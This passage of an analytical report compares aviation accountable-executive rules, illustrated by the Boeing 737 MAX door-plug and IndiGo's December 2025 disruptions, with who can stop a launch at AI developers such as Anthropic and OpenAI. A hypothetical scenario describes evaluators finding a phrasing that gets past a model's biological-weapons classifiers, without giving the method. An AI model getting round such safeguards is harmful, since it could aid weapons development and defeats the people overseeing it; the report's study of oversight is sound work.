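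Whoever sets the staffing and the speed of the production line controls the resources that matter here. The people working on the SMS could open an assessment of the instructions, but production continued meanwhile. An accountable executive with real control over the factory could have slowed production or put an experienced door mechanic on every shift. Boeing's leaders presumably had that power between them, but the SMS did not lead them to use it in time.

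Because Boeing's safety management system (SMS) was voluntary, the FAA had no guidance for overseeing it. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited the SMS or been trained in SMS oversight. The NTSB concluded that the SMS was immature and had not identified the risk in advance. None of the 15 workers, managers and contractors it interviewed from the 737 line could explain what an SMS was. The NTSB could not establish whether pressure on the line had contributed. It dropped a planned survey of Boeing's safety culture after a seven-week strike because it decided the results would no longer reflect conditions in 2023.

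After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them, stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and demanded a plan to fix its quality and safety problems. Senior FAA officials then met Boeing weekly to review its progress. All of these measures applied to the aircraft or the company. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB did not single out an executive either. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

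### IndiGo's accountable manager

India introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours in two phases, in July and November 2025. The government told India's Parliament that IndiGo had assured it of full compliance and confirmed that the airline was ready for the winter schedule. Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, according to NDTV's *IndiGo Fined Rs 22 Crore For Massive Flight Disruptions In December*. More than 300,000 passengers were stuck at airports.

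The Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), the Indian regulator, sent a show-cause notice to IndiGo's chief executive, Pieter Elbers, and its chief operating officer, Isidre Porqueras, who was also the accountable manager. The notice, sent without waiting for an inquiry, required them to explain why the DGCA should not take action. The DGCA also cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%, as The Siasat Daily's *2025 IndiGo crisis* reported.

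A committee of four DGCA officials then examined the airline's planning and found an overriding focus on getting the most out of crews and aircraft, according to ETV Bharat's *Indigo Fined Rs 22.20 Crore For Widespread Flight Disruptions Across Country* (2026). The rosters kept pilots on duty for as long as possible and left very little slack, so the airline could not recover once delays began to spread. The DGCA announced its penalties on 17 January 2026. The table takes its measures from Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions* and its names from Khaleej Times' *IndiGo fined record $2.45 million for December flight cancellations, top official fired* (2026).

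| Executive | What the DGCA did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (Pieter Elbers) | Cautioned him | Inadequate overall oversight of flight operations and crisis management |
| Chief operating officer and accountable manager (Isidre Porqueras) | Warned him | Failure to assess the effect of the winter schedule and the new duty limits |
| Senior vice president, operations control centre (Jason Herter) | Warned him, and told IndiGo to relieve him of his duties and give him no accountable position | Failures in planning and late compliance |
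| Deputy head of flight operations, director of flight operations, and head of crew resource planning | Warned them | Lapses in supervision, staffing and rosters |

This is a strange distribution of penalties if the accountable manager really answers for the operation. The DGCA removed only Herter from his duties, and he was more junior than Porqueras. Herter may have been more directly involved in the planning failures, but the accountable manager is supposed to remain responsible for delegated work. According to The Free Press Journal's *DGCA slaps 22.2 crore fine against IndiGo for December's operational crisis*, the letters to the top executives did threaten harsher personal measures, including the suspension of licences, if such failures happened again.

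The DGCA imposed the fine on the airline. It totalled 222 million rupees, or about $2.45 million. Six separate violations, including failures in the accountable manager's responsibilities, accounted for 18 million. The rest was a daily charge of 3 million rupees for 68 days of non-compliance with the duty limits. The DGCA counted those days up to 10 February, so they included more than three weeks after it announced the penalty.

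The penalty was a record for the DGCA, but Travel Tomorrow (2026) put it at only 0.31% of IndiGo's annual profit. Mark Martin, an aviation consultant quoted in Outlook Business, thought the regulator had let IndiGo off easily. The 10% cut in the schedule may well have cost the airline more than the penalty did.

The DGCA also made IndiGo pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it would release in stages as it verified reforms. According to Nandkeolyar's *IndiGo fined Rs222 million over flight disruptions in December*, IndiGo would get 100 million back once the DGCA had certified changes in leadership and governance, which it expected within three months. Another 100 million depended on board oversight and sustained compliance over nine to fifteen months. The guarantee is probably a better tool than the fine because the money depends on what the airline does next. It also gives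 a stake in the reforms to the board, which has no part in the accountable manager's personal duties.

Elbers was not the accountable manager and had received only a caution, but within months he was no longer chief executive. He had left IndiGo by August 2026, and The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) listed his exit among the consequences of the disruption. His successor was Willie Walsh, the former head of the airlines' international trade association. According to the same article, Rahul Bhatia, the airline's co-founder, feared the duty rules would make Indian airlines less competitive, so the commercial pressure behind the tight rosters remained.

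A chief operating officer runs flight operations, so Porqueras could probably have cancelled flights earlier and in a more orderly way. Avoiding the crisis altogether would have required more pilots or a smaller winter schedule, and those decisions may also involve the chief executive and the finance and sales departments. If Porqueras could not make them alone, IndiGo's accountable manager lacked the control over resources that the American and Canadian rules require. The DGCA faulted Elbers for overall oversight and Porqueras for the schedule, which is consistent with Porqueras either having that control or lacking it.

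The regulator has since fined individuals in a separate matter. According to Akila News' *જાળવણીમાં ખામી બદલ DGCA ની લાલ આંખ* (2026), a December report in the Gujarati press, a maintenance audit in July led to fines totalling 375,000 rupees for certain IndiGo employees, including holders of posts under the aviation rules. The regulator also issued warnings and took action against some employees' authorisations to work. These probably worried the employees more than the fines, which came to roughly $4,000 at January's exchange rate, shared among several people.

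### A signature, or someone to address

None of these cases separates the effect of naming one accountable executive from the effect of having an SMS. The American airline rule introduced both at once, so even a clear fall in accidents after 2015 would not show which had helped. The same problem will arise with the charter operators that must comply by 2027.

A more useful study would compare airlines that all have an SMS but give the role to different people, such as a chief executive at some and an operations chief with a limited budget at others. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that the researchers would need to measure something more common, such as how long an airline takes to deal with a reported hazard. They would also have to allow for the possibility that airlines that choose a powerful accountable executive already cared more about safety. Case studies cannot make this comparison,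 but they can show whether the role works as its supporters expect.

Sceptics can argue that the accountable executive rule mostly amounts to a signature on a document. Boeing is their best example. It had a policy signed by its leaders, a safety officer, a board committee and a safety management system (SMS) that the FAA had accepted, but the people building the aircraft couldn't say what the SMS was. In a statement for its hearing on the expert panel's findings, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that Boeing and the FAA needed effective systems "not in name – but in reality". The Nimrod safety case also supports the sceptics, because it was a document that gave people confidence without making the aircraft safe.

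However, Boeing is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears, because the rule did not yet apply to the company and FAA inspectors were not checking whether anyone had the powers that Part 5 describes. A regulator that never checks who controls the factory's budget will get little more than signatures. This is an argument for inspecting the role properly, but it doesn't show that the role is useless when regulators do inspect it.

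The usual reply to the sceptics is that the role gives the regulator one person to address. The IndiGo case partly supports this. The DGCA knew at once whom to hold to account for the operation, whereas after the Nimrod fire it took a long review to assess where responsibility lay. But the DGCA gave the accountable manager only a warning. It also wrote to the chief executive, so it did not treat the accountable manager as the only person who mattered.

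Sceptics also tend to overlook the risk in letting a company choose its operations chief as accountable manager. The regulator's letters may then go to the operations chief while the chief executive and the board go on setting the budget and the schedule. Elbers did eventually face consequences, but not because of the accountable manager rule.

The FAA grounded Boeing aircraft and limited production, and the DGCA cut IndiGo's flights and held the airline's money. These were the most forceful measures in the two cases, and they didn't depend on a named person. Both regulators could take them because the companies needed their permission to operate. An accountable executive has more reason to listen to a regulator with such powers, and could leave the same letter unanswered if it came from a regulator without them.

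## Safety officers and advisory groups inside AI developers

Each AI developer decides for itself who may stop a launch, and describes the arrangement in its frontier safety framework. No regulator checks before a launch whether anyone at the developer has the powers of an accountable executive. Anthropic gives a safety officer a share in the launch decision. OpenAI's chief executive decides, informed by an advisory group. Most other large developers leave the decision to councils or senior executives.

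### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it the company must keep a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO has six listed duties, and Anthropic may add others:

1. propose updates to the policy when it needs them
2. approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
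3. review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to see that they fit the policy
4. oversee how the company implements the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources
5. receive reports that someone may have broken the policy, and deal with them
6. make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The RSO differs from an airline's safety manager mainly in having a duty to approve "relevant" decisions, whereas the safety manager usually only advises. The duty covers both development and deployment, and the company counts internal use as deployment, so on paper the RSO's approval matters well before a launch. The policy does not define "relevant", and the RSO also interprets the policy, so a determined officer could apply the word to almost any important model, and a more compliant one to very few.

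An accountable executive must control resources, whereas the RSO only has to oversee their allocation. The policy gives the RSO no budget, staff or reserved share of the company's computing capacity. If too few people are testing a safeguard, the RSO can object, but someone else may have to reassign staff, and that person might need the same engineers to work on the product.

Anthropic's main procedure for risk decisions is the Risk Report, published every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors. The board and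 the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every launch. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days. The policy doesn't specify who signs these analyses. At an ordinary launch, the last joint determination may therefore be several months old, and only the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions applies.

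Some of the checking on internal use happens afterwards, when the next Risk Report must discuss how the company decided to use such models and whether those decisions still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on the review that takes place before internal use begins.

### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The policy has no rule for what happens if the two people who make the ultimate determination disagree. Both may have to agree, so that either can block a plan. The blogger thezvi reads version 3.0 in roughly this way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He lists veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust, but adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company.

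The chief executive could also prevail, as he would in most disputes with a member of his staff. The policy does not explicitly prevent this. It sets no term of office for the RSO and no procedure for appointing or dismissing one, so the chief executive may be able to replace an officer who refuses to approve a launch.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO inform the board after they have approved a report. The policy has no procedure for asking the board to settle a disagreement between them about a report, though the RSO could still contact a director informally.

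A requirement that both agree seems to fit the wording best, because a plan that the RSO has rejected does not have the approval of "the CEO and RSO". Anthropic could have made this explicit, as it did for a different decision. The company must get a full external review if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust judges that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for an outsider to assess it, and the report covers a model above a certain level of capability. There is no similar sentence about stopping a launch.

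If both approvals really are necessary, Anthropic's arrangement has an advantage over the FAA's single accountable executive because neither person can accept a serious risk alone. Its disadvantage is that, after an accident, each could say they had relied on the other.

### The people who have held the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its chief technology officer, served as Responsible Scaling Officer for about the first year of the role. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. Both men had senior technical jobs at a company that makes its money from the models they had to assess.

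Their rank probably helped them as RSO. A co-founder is harder to ignore than a compliance manager, and a chief technology officer can assign engineers to a problem. The reporting rules are also written for a senior RSO, since staff must be able to report a violation to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Any money and staff an RSO controls probably come with his other job. If Anthropic gave the post to someone without another senior job, the duties would be the same but the officer would have much less power.

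The other job also reduces the RSO's independence. Outside organisations that review a Risk Report for Anthropic may not have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The RSO doesn't have to meet any such conditions. Airline managers have a similar conflict when they accept risks in their own area, but a separate safety manager can raise the issue with their superiors. At Anthropic, the RSO is supposed to be both the safety specialist and one of the decision-makers.

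Version 3.4 does not name the RSO, so it isn't certain who held the post at the end of 2026. Thezvi's reference to the chief science officer suggests that Kaplan was still the RSO in February. In a November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he led much of Anthropic's safety work and that the company would soon report on where it stood relative to the policy, but he did not call himself the RSO. An airline, by contrast, has to give its regulator the accountable executive's name.

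### How the duties changed

In version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) mainly had to see that the company carried out its commitments. Fixed rules and tests determined more of the outcome, and the board was to approve the evaluations in advance. Version 2.0, of October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. Anthropic thought this more practical because its best tests kept changing, but the chief executive and the RSO then had to decide whether the argument was good enough.

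Anthropic reviewed its compliance at the same time and found several lapses, which are listed in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This second lapse is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic, which was then assessing its own work, judged that all of the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

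The RSO's judgement became more important again when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, but the job description has become narrower. Under version 2.0, the RSO was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, chiefly by making sure that the policy was well designed and carried out. Under version 3.4, the RSO is responsible for implementing the policy, and can fulfil that duty by faithfully following a weak one. The ICAO standard for accountable executives is narrower than the American rule in much the same way.

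Version 2.0 also required the RSO to tell the board promptly about violations that posed a material risk of catastrophe. The company as a whole now has that duty, and if a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the people who receive it must be a director. This is an improvement, since an RSO should not control complaints about himself. But in July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share the full, unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth, but fewer colleagues can now check everything on which the chief executive and the RSO based their decision.

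### Outside checks on the RSO's judgement

Under the policy, outsiders can criticise the RSO's decisions but cannot reverse them. Version 3.2 (April 2026) let the trust request an external review of a Risk Report and required the trust's approval of the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, subject to confidentiality. They should comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report, but Anthropic does not have to delay a launch until they do.

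An example from November 2026 is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public data to examine Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, where AI systems do so much of the work of developing AI that progress accelerates sharply. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose any removals.

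Five days later, Anthropic amended its stock market prospectus to state that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Roughly, a company meets this threshold when the pace of AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly one of the reasons. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. The day before the amendment, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

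As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but together they make the policy hard to apply. The policy requires the full external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above this threshold. It is debatable whether a conclusion about the company's future progress counts if no particular model has crossed it. The policy leaves such judgement calls to the RSO, so he would decide whether outsiders must review a report that he and the chief executive have approved. The trust could still request a review.

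The RSO does best on the first of the four questions. The officer probably has a veto over important launches, though not the final say alone. The role gives the officer no control over money, staff or computing capacity, and the RSO is responsible for implementing the policy, not for the outcome. The policy neither provides for a deputy to make the decisions nor forbids one. The board and the trust can act inside the company, but the policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary, gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule the RSO.

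### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its chief executive

At OpenAI it is much clearer who decides. An appendix to version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the roles. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

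OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of safety leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews evidence in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has reached a threshold of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. The SAG can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper research.

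If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report describing the planned safeguards, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend the launch, request further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. It must keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

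All of these recommendations go to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, which it defines as the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates. That person:

- appoints the SAG's members and its chair
- makes the final decision on whether to launch
- accepts any residual risk
- provides the resources for carrying out the framework, such as extra work on safeguards

The chief executive or designee may also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI adds that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by refusing to finish the discussion, so the chief executive need not wait for a late recommendation.

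SAG members serve for one year, after which the chief executive or designee may reappoint them. This is meant to combine experience with fresh views. The chief executive or designee also receives the group's recommendations, so a member who often recommends delays relies on the person receiving that advice for reappointment. The chair makes final decisions when needed, so a divided group can still produce a recommendation. OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

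The SAG makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That decision could matter a good deal, since a model outside the framework is exempt from the whole procedure. But these decisions determine which evidence the company looks at, and none of them stops a launch.

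The group's members are senior people with other jobs, so it also depends on others to run tests and can't do much without the results. In the earlier Beta version of the framework, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which ran evaluations, forecast risks and reported regularly to the SAG. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but the company disputes this.

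OpenAI's most recent description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), may give the SAG a smaller role. It requires a safety review at each stage of a model's development and states that the resulting determinations may be reviewed with the SAG. In the 2025 framework, the SAG's review was a regular step for every launch within its scope. The word "may" could cover models outside that scope, so it is not enough to conclude that OpenAI has made the step optional.

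### How close OpenAI's chief executive comes to an accountable executive

The SAG assesses risk but, like most airline safety managers, has neither the final say nor control of resources. The chief executive has the final say over launches, controls the resources and accepts the residual risk, so his role is the closest in these frameworks to that of the accountable executive.

The main difference is that an accountable executive can't delegate final authority, whereas OpenAI's chief executive may designate someone else to make all the final decisions. The framework contains no statement that he remains accountable for the result. It also doesn't restrict whom he may choose, so the designee could be a safety specialist or an executive who has promised customers the new model by a certain date.

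OpenAI sets limits on what the chief executive should decide. It has committed not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the higher standard. These commitments leave less discretion than Anthropic's current policy. But the SAG only assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive may reject its assessment. To launch a model after the SAG has found its safeguards insufficient, the chief executive would have to maintain that they are sufficient.

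OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a Risk Report when an argument about competition plays a major part in a decision. OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions but doesn't require the board's approval in advance.

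The companies also differ in who may change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes and sends a recommendation through the usual process to the chief executive. He could therefore change a commitment he found inconvenient, although the board has a general power to reverse decisions.

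### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI describe their internal roles more briefly. The descriptions here come from their 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so some role titles may have changed since.

At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to review and approve the company's response when a model reaches one of the company's warning levels. The February 2025 framework gives three examples of such bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached a critical level becomes generally available only after the appropriate body finds the argument for its safety adequate. That body therefore seems able to withhold approval, which would give it more power than the SAG. But the framework does not specify in advance which council decides,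 and a council can't be questioned about its decision in the way one executive can.

Microsoft comes closer to naming the people who decide. Its staff send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, arguing that the model's risk is low enough and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision, and are also responsible for judging whether staff have made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This duty is useful because an executive who only reads a summary of the results could otherwise blame the testers for anything it left out.

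At Meta, a leadership team reviews the residual risk and may ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Amazon's evaluators must report any model above a critical threshold to the senior vice president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. The senior vice president probably controls the engineers who could improve the safeguards, but also has the most to lose from a delay. The chief security officer may offset that conflict of interest, depending on how much weight the others give to the officer's objections.

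xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk such as the misuse of its models for weapons. Their task resembles that of the FAA's process owners, but the framework does not give them the power to refuse a launch.

| Developer | Safety role | Who decides on a launch | Who controls the resources | May they delegate the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO, who also takes part in the decision | Chief executive and RSO, with no rule for a disagreement | RSO oversees the allocation but has no budget under the policy | Not stated |
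| OpenAI | SAG, which recommends | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and compliance councils | The appropriate council must approve if the model has reached a critical level | Not assigned to the councils | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and make a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance | Not stated, though they probably control some | Yes |
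| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | Evaluators, who report to senior leaders | Senior leaders must approve the safeguards | Not stated, though they probably control a great deal | Not stated |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A power marked "not stated" may still exist. Amazon's senior leaders, for example, can spend money without a safety framework that allows them to. But an outsider can't tell from these documents whether the person who finds a problem with a model can get it fixed. Of the seven frameworks, only OpenAI's clearly gives the final decision and the resources to the same person. None of the roles depends on a regulator's acceptance, so if one of these companies appointed someone without real power, its own board would be the most obvious body to object.

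### Two days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Tuesday its evaluators find that a new way of phrasing requests gets past the classifiers meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. They report that the safeguards are inadequate. The product team replies that the method is obscure and that they can improve the classifiers within a month.

At Anthropic, the evaluators cannot stop the launch, but they can go to the RSO, who can withhold approval if the launch is a relevant deployment decision, as it surely is. The chief executive can also stop the launch, whatever the RSO thinks. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 of the policy that it may pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the chief executive announced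 a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

If the chief executive wants to go ahead with a deployment and the RSO refuses, the policy leaves open whose decision prevails, and they have two days to settle it. The RSO can cite the duties to approve deployment decisions and interpret the policy, while the chief executive can cite his authority to run the company. If he launches anyway, he has probably broken the policy, but it provides no automatic penalty. The board could overrule him if somebody told it in time.

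The opposite problem arises if the RSO and the chief executive both want to launch. The company has promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological weapons, and a launch with weaker classifiers might break that promise. It has also promised to keep its practices in line with the last Risk Report, but it may deviate from that report if it tracks the change and reports it, generally in the next Risk Report. The two executives could describe the weakness as temporary and go ahead. The evaluators may then submit an anonymous complaint, which the company must investigate promptly. If it confirms the complaint and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. None of these steps has a deadline or suspends the launch, so the company could release the model before it notifies the board.

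At OpenAI, the evaluators' finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The company can ask the SAG to handle it under a fast-track procedure, and the SAG's chair should work with the chief executive on an immediate response. Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends releasing the model only to trusted customers until the classifiers are better. The chief executive or a designee may accept the recommendation, postpone the whole launch, or reject the advice and launch as planned. Either may also decide before the SAG has met.

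If the model has High capability in biology, he would have to claim that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk even though the SAG has found that they don't. The board can overrule him, but the SAG can't. The board's Safety and Security Committee may demand information, but according to the framework, it gets its reports from the chief executive or designee. The SAG has no formal way to take its objection to the committee. A member who wanted the directors to know before Thursday would have to contact them personally or raise a concern under the company's general policy for employees.

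An airline's safety manager has no formal way to appeal to the board either, but an FAA inspector may later ask to see the airline's risk assessment. Neither developer promises regulators similar access in its framework.

Someone also has to repair the classifiers. OpenAI's chief executive can postpone the launch and assign engineers and computing capacity to the repair the same day. Anthropic's RSO may be able to hold the model back, but unless his other job puts him in charge of the right engineers, he has to ask a colleague for them, and that colleague may be the one who wanted to launch on Thursday.

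## Board committees and trusts that can overrule management

If an AI developer's managers insist on a launch that its safety staff oppose, usually only the board of directors can overrule the managers. OpenAI has given much of this oversight to a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors. Neither body runs its company, so each can act only if it learns of management's decisions while there is still time to change them.

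### Reviewing a decision and making it

In the case of the Thursday launch, a board that can only reverse the chief executive's decision has to hear about the fault in the classifiers, learn enough to be sure it matters, and agree on a response. If the directors are travelling, divided or unaware of the fault, the launch goes ahead. If the company needed their approval in advance, their absence or division would delay the launch.

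Some decisions are also harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo the help the model has already given someone building a weapon. It can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. Directors who stop a launch still depend on the managers they overruled to fix the model.

To use either power, directors need information that doesn't come only from the people they are checking. They also need time, because most of them have other jobs and can't study a technical risk assessment overnight. And they need seats that management can't take away, because directors who expect to be removed for opposing the chief executive have a good reason not to do so.

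### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed him on 17 November, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Over the following weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing capacity, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. By 22 November the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Of the four, only D'Angelo still has a seat, and he now sits on the SSC, as Inside Philanthropy notes.

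People disagree about why the dismissal was reversed. Many point to the employees, who were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The directors could appoint a new chief executive, and named two in three days, but they couldn't run the company without its engineers.

Others give more weight to Microsoft. It had no vote on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers OpenAI depended on. Without Microsoft's offer of jobs, the employees' threat to leave would have been far less credible. Its position was much like that of an airline's parent company that controls the money while the airline's accountable executive has the final say.

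Another explanation is the way the directors handled Altman's removal. They gave Microsoft almost no warning and never told the staff in any detail what Altman had done, so employees had little reason to side with the board. Toner later defended the secrecy, arguing that Altman would have worked to undermine the board if he had known about the plan.

Altman's supporters could reply that the directors were wrong to dismiss him and that his return corrected the mistake. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products. However, OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Toner has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information from the board and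 that it learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

These explanations are compatible, but the employees' threat was probably decisive. The directors had resisted a weekend of pressure from investors and gave way only after the letter. It is impossible to tell from one case whether a fuller explanation would have kept enough of the staff on the directors' side.

The episode is a harder test than a safety committee will usually face. Dismissing a popular chief executive is far more disruptive to a company than postponing a model by a month, and employees would probably have accepted a delay. But a board would also threaten dismissal if a chief executive ignored its order to delay. At OpenAI, dismissal failed, and most of the directors who opposed Altman lost their seats in the settlement, even though he had no formal power to remove them.

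According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure. That effort eventually let two state attorneys general set conditions on how the company oversees safety.

### The SSC from advisory group to veto

At first the SSC could only advise. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that the committee's members were four directors (Bret Taylor, the chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, whose decisions most needed checking. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

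One result was a different committee, made up of four directors and described as independent in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was no longer a member, although he kept his seat on the board.

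The new committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether it could delay one alone. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models, and it would also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams. Those meetings matter because the chief executive might leave out his staff's concerns.

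### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its new structure, because it was a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California and both officials supervise such organisations. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed its plan after the two officials intervened.

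In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The conditions appear in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). For the control of launches, the most important are these:

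- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, not of the company.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.
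- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The SSC's power to halt a launch even when a model meets the thresholds adds to OpenAI's framework, because the chief executive can't overcome the committee's objection by pointing out that the model passed its tests. The condition on the company's directors supports this power. It covers all the SSC's decisions, so the directors can't cite the financial cost of a delay as a reason to resist it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, called that condition a critical foundation for the others.

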